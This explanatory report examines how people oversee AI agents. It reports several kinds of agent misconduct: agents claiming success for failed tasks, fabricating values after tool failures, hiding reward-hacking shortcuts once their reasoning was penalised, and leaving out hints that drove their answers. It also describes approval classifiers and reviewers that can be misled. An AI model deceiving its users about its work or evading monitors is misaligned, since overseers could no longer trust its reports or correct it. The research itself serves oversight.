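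RecordRoute also scores each step separately by its words, so the same problem probably explains some of its success. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent systems it hadn't seen in training, it was right 49% of the time, no better than always picking the last step. The figures for natural failures are therefore a much better guide to what a user could expect.

Narrowing the fault to a few steps might still save time. On the short logs, RecordRoute's top three suggestions included the faulty step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random suggestions. A developer could check three steps fairly quickly, but a user would also need to understand them.

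### Why a complete log may not reveal the cause

People find this difficult too. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure, although most of the logs had no more than ten steps. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When an agent had failed to find something online, the experts had to visit the websites themselves to see whether the information was there.

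A failure may also have no single cause. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that another dataset, TRAIL, contains 841 errors in 148 logs, almost six per log. Researchers also define the responsible step differently. Suppose the tuition pipeline had a checking step that failed to catch the wrong prices. Zhang and colleagues would blame the extraction step, because correcting it would have saved the run, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checking step, because the run was recoverable until then. Fixing either step could give the user the right table, so a tool that names only one may hide a repair that would work.

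Nothing in the tuition record marks step two as faulty, because the step ran normally and returned a real price from the right page. The cause is a question nobody asked, which a log of what happened doesn't show. An agent's written reasoning might mention the second price, but that reasoning can be incomplete or false. Attribution methods also start from a run that someone already knows has failed. Many tests of these methods supply the correct answer, which the person who asked about tuition doesn't have. In Chen and colleagues' tests, withholding the correct answer lowered accuracy on full records from 30% to 26%.

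User studies give only limited support for summaries and visual traces, which developers often propose as a remedy for long logs. AgentGUI helped people look things up in finished runs, such as how an agent spent its time, but that is easier than working out why its answer is wrong. Rewinding runs in AGDebugger didn't help people describe errors any better, and the developers who used ICE's traces to find faults already knew the correct answers.

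None of these studies isolated the effect of a summary. A summary could easily make the tuition error harder to find, because a model that treats one price as enough for the table may do the same in the summary.

Linking each figure directly to its source might help more, much as GenTune links an object in a picture to the words that describe it. Clicking on $12,000 could open the saved fee page at the right line, where the user would see $38,000 beside it without reading a log. This would do little for omissions, though. If the extraction step had skipped a compulsory fee listed on another page, the table would have no figure to click on.

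## Whether the account shown matches what the system did

A saved fee page shows where $12,000 came from, but most interfaces give more space to the model's account of its work. An interface may show recorded actions, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, or a summary written afterwards. These can look similar on screen, but a user can't check them in the same way.

| What the interface shows | Tuition example | How a user could check it |
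|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | "Opened the fee page at 10:02" | Open the saved page |
| Written reasoning | "This page lists undergraduate tuition, so I'll use that figure" | Only indirectly, by changing an input and running the step again |
| Later summary | "Collected official tuition from all ten universities" | Compare it with the recorded actions |

Ordinary software records an action when it happens, and the page or file involved exists apart from the model. A log that the agent writes itself lacks this advantage because it is just another summary.

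A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and is unrelated to chains in the sense of fixed pipelines. This reasoning often helps the model reach an answer, but it can leave out things that affected the result. Researchers call it faithful if it does mention what drove the answer. A summary of the reasoning can leave out still more. ChatGPT's deep research shows a summary in place of the original reasoning, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that Google and Anthropic seem to do the same.

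### How often written reasoning leaves out what mattered

Researchers usually can't tell why a model gave a particular answer, so they plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer.
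3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The test used six kinds of hint across 41,832 runs, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. An earlier test found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are rough because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

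*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, compared the reasoning with the answer users would see. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. The analysis searched for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern" that can appear in long reasoning without referring to the hint, so the true gap may be smaller.

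Pipelines get much of their information from tools rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then measured how often an answer followed the user's leanings without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

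U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that followed the user's leanings, and V is the share of those answers for which the reasoning recorded the decision to do so. For example, if half of the answers follow the user's leanings and the reasoning records this for 60% of that half, U is 50% × 40% = 20%.

U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for all 15 models when the information came from a tool. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's leanings from raw material such as emails than when a short profile stated them. A second model that judged the reasoning found more recorded decisions for every model tested, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates.

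In the tuition example, an agent with access to the user's email might find an in-state address, use resident tuition rates, and never mention the address. The result would suit a user who still lives at that address but mislead one who has moved.

Telling the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning left out more of the information in the user's message.

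### A training run that hid shortcuts

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Google meant the penalty to discourage the shortcuts themselves but accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

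The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. Yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

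This was one small run and "not part of any production model", so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Users can't tell from the reasoning whether a developer has followed this policy, so they depend on the developer to disclose it.

### Agents that report failed steps as finished

An agent can also be wrong about whether it did something at all. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told simulated customers with the final state of the company's database. In one case, an agent announced a $686 refund that wasn't in the database. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent's last message claimed success.

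Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checks discourage false reports, but telecom is only one setting and may differ from the others in other ways.

Having another model read the transcript was a poor substitute for checking the database. Even when Advani gave the judging models the full task specification, none had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program trained to recognize the wording of false reports reached an AUC of 0.83.

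False reports can start when a tool fails without returning an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked models for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it invented a value, passed on unusable data as the answer, or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error, but 45% of responses were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. The overall rate was 14.1%.

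Sethi and colleagues checked nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for the model on what to do in this situation. When they added one sentence requiring the model to state, before it answered, whether the retrieval had succeeded, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had less success with instructions in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results, switched sources or fabricated files without reporting it, and prompt changes reduced this only slightly. A single lookup is simpler than many of those tasks, which may explain the difference. Both studies used older models, so current rates may be lower.

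*DecepEval* (2026), a newer set of tests that covers concealed failures, defines deception as misleading behaviour in pursuit of a goal. A user who reads a false report can't tell whether it served a goal or was a mistake. Either way, the user needs evidence of what happened from a source other than the agent.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations could help people catch these errors, but they could also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources.

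Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. Readers of the tuition report would have no such warning, because its table and text agree.

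Those explanations were arguments for an answer, not records of how a model reached it. Palod and colleagues also tested written reasoning. They recruited high school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems that the participants were unlikely to solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

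| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the paper's other results.)

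The table doesn't fully support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation really helped. Compared with the answer alone, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. Full reasoning and the two-sided explanation both increased correct judgements by six points, which could be chance with about 190 judgements per group. It is clearer that no explanation helped very much, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

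The two-sided explanation still looks promising because it was the only one that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers. For the tuition table, the argument against the answer might be that some prices apply only to residents, but the model would have to detect that restriction first.

People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants saw reasoning with deliberately inserted flaws, and their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. They were also poor at noticing omissions, the kind of flaw in the tuition report.

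### Using reasoning as partial evidence

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful if people treat what it mentions differently from what it leaves out. A user who reads that the agent couldn't open a PDF and used a third-party website has good reason to check that price, but would learn much less from reasoning that mentions no problem. Young's comparison used a weak keyword method, but it suggests that reasoning reveals more than answers do. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for the answers.

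OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* makes a stronger case. The researchers used one model to check another's reasoning for signs of cheating during coding tasks. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

Gema and colleagues found less benefit from showing a monitor the reasoning. Their monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, looked for answers tailored to the user's leanings and had an average AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when given both the reasoning and the answer. Seeing the reasoning added at most 0.02, and had no detectable benefit when the information came from a tool. A plausible explanation is that cheating on a coding task takes planning, which a model may write down, while leaning towards a user's opinion takes very little planning. If so, reading the reasoning would help more with finding elaborate cheating than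 with finding an unstated assumption about tuition.

Its value may also fall if models write down less of their work. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

### What an interface can do

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that AI products come with instructions to "double-check" results but almost no means of doing so. Besides linking figures to their sources, an interface could link each claim about the work to the recorded action behind it. The sentence "Collected official tuition from all ten universities" would link to ten page visits, and a user could see that one was to a third-party website. Software, rather than the model, should create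 these links from the record, because models don't reliably cite their sources even when instructed to. The interface should mark any claim without a matching action as unsupported.

The same display could show whether each tool call returned usable data and whether a promised change happened. It would mark "Refund processed" as confirmed only if the software had found the refund in the database. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that links to sources would help, though only if people open them.

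Each summary should be labeled as written by a model afterwards and should let readers open the records it covers. The label probably won't make many people more careful, but it would at least stop a summary from looking like a log.

Users also need a way to rerun one step with a changed input, which would let them do a small version of the planted-hint experiment. Someone who suspects that an old address affected the choice of price could remove the address and rerun the extraction step. If the price changes, the address may have mattered, even if it never appeared in the reasoning.

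One rerun isn't enough, because any difference could be luck. Suppose the address has no effect and the model is equally likely to give either price. One run with the address and one without it would still give different prices half the time. But there would be only a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) that five runs with the address would all give the resident price and five without it would all give the other price.

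Rerunning a step takes little effort when the step only reads a web page, but it is unsuitable for steps that send emails or make payments, unless the interface can simulate them. Rerunning a step without changing anything tests only whether it is consistent. For example, if an extraction step always takes the first price on the page, and that price is $12,000, it will return $12,000 every time.

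## Deciding when the system must ask for approval

A system can't rerun a payment to find out whether it was a good idea, so it must decide before making the payment whether to ask the user. A check-in is a pause at which the system asks the user for information, a choice or approval. If there are too few check-ins, the user has no say in important decisions. Asking users to approve too many actions causes approval fatigue, a decline in attention that leads them to agree without reading.

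Developers have five main ways to decide when the system asks:

- **Before every action.** The tuition agent asks before it opens each fee page and before it writes each file.
- **At milestones.** It shows the user all ten prices before averaging anything.
- **By fixed rule.** It asks before sending any email, whatever the email says.
- **By classifier.** A second model examines each proposed action and allows or blocks it.
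- **From past decisions.** It stops asking about emails once the user has approved several.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to act without the user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user often, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Each of the paper's five levels is named after the user's role. The last column here adds the ways of asking that best fit each role.

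| Role | What the user does | Tuition example | Way of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | The user opens each page and asks the agent to find the price | Before every action |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The user edits the plan and handles the state universities | At milestones |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback | The agent asks which price to compare | At milestones |
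| Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent asks for permission to email a university | Fixed rule, classifier or past decisions |
| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The user receives the report | None |

The number of questions an agent asks only loosely matches the role its user plays. Feng and colleagues would say that an agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. But someone who answers "may I open this page?" 30 times can only accept or reject steps the agent has planned, which makes them closer to an approver than an operator. A single question about which price to compare would give the same person more influence over the report.

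At the approver level, Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They worry that an agent with its own goals could take advantage of a user who has stopped paying attention. They also point out that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not recognize which ones are consequential.

### Calculating when to ask

Milestones work only if they come at useful moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate when those moments occur. They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step had to be checked.

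When a result looked wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while the agent redid everything from that point. The model puts a time on each part of this routine. If the user has checked everything up to step *i*, and the system next asks after step *j*, the expected time still to come is:

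T(i, j) = c + p·V(j) + Σₘ qₘ [dₘ + fₘ + rₘ + V(m − 1)]

- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm whether the work so far is right.
- *p* is the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right.
- *V(j)* is the expected time after step *j* if all later checks come at the best moments.
- *qₘ* is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, and the sum covers each step from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *dₘ*, *fₘ* and *rₘ* are the times needed to find that error, explain the correction and redo the steps from *m* to *j*.
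- *V(m − 1)* is there because the user still has to check the redone steps.

The software works backwards from the last step and, at each point, picks the *j* that gives the shortest time. In the paper's example, an agent takes five steps whose chances of being right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

All five steps are right only 32% of the time, so a single check at the end has a 68% chance of revealing an error. Finding and fixing the error then takes six units of work, wherever it first occurs. For example, if the first error is in step two, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes four. A check after step two has a 51% chance of revealing an error, but finding and fixing it takes only three units.

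| When the system asks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 units |
| After steps two and five | 7.5 units |
| After step five only | 9.7 units |

These totals follow from the formula and include any repeated checks. They leave out the first run and the time spent explaining corrections, which are the same for every schedule. The best schedule has an early check because the first two steps are the least reliable and an error there spoils the most work.

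Zhou and colleagues then tested such schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did each task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. Both runs had an error in the same place.

The model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

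These results are good evidence against leaving every check to the end when agents often fail. But the timed comparison covered only runs with an error, and in a run without one, extra checks can only add time. Participants also didn't try a simpler schedule, such as a check every four steps, so the benefit may come from having some intermediate checks rather than from calculating the best schedule.

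The model also assumes that a person who checks will notice any error. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. A user who didn't know that universities charge two prices would probably confirm the extraction step, and the model would then treat that step as correct for the rest of the run.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code used to ask before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this default was safe but kept users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

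Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. On its own, the rate is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. An automatic reviewer at OpenAI, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

The figure for rejected plans shows that people often have feedback on a plan, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than single commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one in Claude Code can simply mean asking for changes.

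Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of them had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that allowed any Python program to run, which lets through almost anything.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Asking for approval of everything can therefore protect people less than asking rarely, because some of them turn the requests off.

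### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured directly whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

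The testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the other 110.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
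| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and this human review would have stopped 943 commands, a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, whereas at their average rate they would have caught about 16.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier running. If the classifier handled most requests, people would see fewer and might read each one more carefully. They might also read less carefully because they trusted the classifier.

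Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

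With only one planted command per person, the test gives a rate for the group but little evidence of how reliable any individual is. The code wasn't the testers' own, and they may have assumed nothing in it needed protecting. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than they would be at work.

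The figures also leave out false alarms, and a reviewer that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's staff. The gap between 14% and 89% is so large that these reservations probably don't reverse the result for obvious dangers, but they make 14% a poor estimate of how often a developer would stop a dangerous command in their own project.

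Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, the manual sessions include more work where a mistake can cause serious harm, and that alone could explain the difference.

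### How the classifiers decide

Anthropic calls its classifier-based setting auto mode. As Anthropic first described it, the software handles each action in this order:

1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block too much.
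4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks again, this time reasoning before it answers.

The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more of the dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

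The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue that the user "implicitly approved" something. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, gives a second agent more information than Anthropic's classifier receives. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewing agent typically gets the main agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but none of its hidden reasoning. The extra information lets the reviewer check, for example, where a file name came from, but it might also include text that misleads the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier performed worse when it received this kind of material.

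Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, the reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the main agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

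In tests with invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people testing its defences have misled it into approving commands. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Harmless actions that don't serve the user

The tuition error would pass all of these checks. Opening a public fee page changes nothing, and writing $12,000 into a file in the project folder is an ordinary edit. Auto-review wouldn't examine an edit inside the sandbox. A person approving every action would be unlikely to catch the error either, because "open fee page" and "write price table" don't mention residency.

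The classifiers consider the user's intent only to judge whether the user authorized a risky action. They don't judge whether a harmless action helps the user, so a system whose classifiers judge authorization well can still fill a report with the wrong prices.

Auto mode may even make such errors more likely. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a saved set of instructions explicitly relies on them. Users are probably glad to lose most permission requests, but a clarifying question could reveal that there are two prices.

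Co-planning gives people another chance to catch the error, and the 39% rejection rate suggests they use such chances. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a move away from plan approval in its browser assistant. With manual approval, the older version proposes a plan and works within it, asking again only before sensitive actions or departures from the plan. The newer version may ask a question or two, then requests approval before each action. This could easily produce more requests while giving the user less to decide.

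### What the products do by default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode has since become the usual starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

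The October change also affects people who use Claude for things other than programming. Anthropic's published data from August covers only Claude Code, so it provides little direct evidence about email or office documents. There, a harmful action may be an ordinary-looking message sent to the wrong person.

OpenAI's current defaults are more cautious. Its *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Auto-review and full access appear in the desktop app's menu only after the user enables them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for connected services such as email.

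| Product and setting | When the user has to decide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | When a fixed rule requires it or the classifier keeps blocking actions | Usual default |
| Claude in Chrome, "Automatically approve" | Before certain sensitive actions, and sometimes after a block | Default in the newer side panel |
| ChatGPT desktop app, "Ask for approval" | Before the agent uses the internet or leaves its workspace | Recommended for most tasks |
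| ChatGPT desktop app, Auto-review | When the agent can't find a safer alternative to a refused action | User must enable it |
| ChatGPT connected apps | Always, before changes, before riskier actions, or never | Options vary by account and app |

Both companies also limit how many times an agent can be refused before the system steps in. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's software interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

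Fixed rules remain useful alongside a classifier because they are predictable. Claude Code treats an instruction such as "don't push" (don't send code to the shared copy) as a reason to block that action. But that instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, while a fixed rule stays in force. OpenAI's fixed rules let its own coding agents reach expected websites, keep them off blocked ones, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

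People can also use fixed rules to reserve decisions for themselves that have little to do with danger. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each comment before it goes out. Both wanted a say in what Claude told other people on their behalf, even though a classifier might find nothing wrong with the messages.

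### Hedwig

To write approval rules, people must know their preferences in advance. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that learns from a developer's responses when to ask. They first surveyed 21 experienced programmers, of whom eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig first applies hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", which no amount of trust can override. It then describes each remaining action using 13 numbers. They include the size of the change, how risky that type of change is, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. A standard statistical method called logistic regression turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

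score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

Each *x* is one of the 13 numbers, and each *w* is the weight that Hedwig gives it. The constant *b* sets the starting point. After every decision, the software adjusts the weights slightly towards the answer the developer gave. In the paper's demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

- **Above 0.90:** the action goes ahead and appears only in a summary at the end.
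- **From 0.20 to 0.90:** the action goes ahead, but Hedwig marks it for the developer to inspect after the run.
- **Below 0.20:** Hedwig stops and asks.

This is quite permissive. If the score is read as the chance that the developer would approve, an action with only a 25% chance would still go ahead.

Hedwig also saves the developer's corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Developers can view its weights and withdraw trust from one area, such as all changes to a program's public interface, without resetting everything else. At the end of a session, it reports how many check-ins the rules and score triggered and how many the model started because it was unsure.

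Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks that together involved 11 write operations. They made up a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Hedwig 20 invented past decisions for each. For comparison, they gave Claude Code each developer's preferences as written instructions. Another model judged which of the 11 operations needed a check-in.

| Invented developer | System | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
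|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code made two changes without asking, although its instructions required it to ask first. This is a reason not to rely on written preferences alone. But Hedwig asked the permissive developer four times when no question was needed, only two fewer times than it asked the cautious one. The test had one run per condition and no real developers, and Shukla and colleagues describe it as illustrative.

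A separate exercise also raises doubts about what Hedwig learned. According to the paper, a positive shift in a weight pushes the score towards automatic approval. But the weight for risky types of change shifted by +0.24 for the cautious developer and by −0.33 for the permissive one, the opposite of what their preferences should produce. Either the paper's description of the signs is reversed or Hedwig learned this weight incorrectly.

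### Learning from approvals that nobody read

Users may approve a request because they read it and agreed, or because they wanted it to go away, and the system records both as approval. If a system had learned from the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would have recorded approval for 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. After 50 requests, about 95% of what it learned about dangerous commands would have been wrong.

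Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% on past decisions as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, and then lets low-risk plans go ahead without approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so a typical user would meet that threshold if Hedwig counted those requests. Yet the same users reject 39% of plans. A system that learned from their quick approvals of commands could therefore remove plan approval, the check-in where they object most often.

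Hedwig has some protection against this. Its hard constraints always apply, and plans that involve security or files with a poor record still need approval. It also records how carefully a developer reviews changes and could use this to give hasty approvals less weight, but the 90% rule counts every approval equally.

These mistakes are hard to correct because once a system stops asking about a type of action, the user has fewer chances to refuse it, so the record stays favourable until someone inspects the results or notices damage. Asking less could also help, because a user who no longer has to approve routine actions may pay more attention to the rest. Shukla and colleagues haven't run a user study, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

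Refusals and corrections are better evidence of what people want than approvals are, because they take more effort. A system that learned mainly from them would have good evidence for becoming stricter. It would need other evidence to become more permissive, such as signs that the user had inspected the finished work and been happy with it.

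## What supervising agents demands of people and does to them

Refusing and correcting an agent takes effort, and people who supervise agents every day have to decide where to direct it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about this in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Most people would probably find supervision harder than these developers did.

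Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers had wanted a wider mix, but confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The 12 came from separate teams, and the five outsiders described similar experiences, but Microsoft's tools and rules may still have shaped the results.

### How developers supervise agents

| Form of supervision | Example |
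|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Listing files that the agent may never delete |
| Co-planning | Splitting a task into small parts that the developer can test separately |
| Live monitoring | Watching the log and stopping an agent that is stuck |
| Later review | Reading the changed code or running tests on it |

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so this division partly reflects their questions.

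Developers differed most in how much they tried to control agents in advance. One called the file of standing instructions "the most important asset" and constantly improved it, while another had hardly touched the default settings. Several felt they had little control over an agent whatever they did. In some cases another team had configured the agent, and the developers using it didn't know which model it ran on.

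Developers planning with an agent found it hard to judge how much detail to give. One developer left an agent to work alone, and it made an important technical decision in one part of the project and hours later made another that conflicted with it. But writing everything down can take longer than doing the task, and developers often couldn't tell beforehand what an agent would fail to infer.

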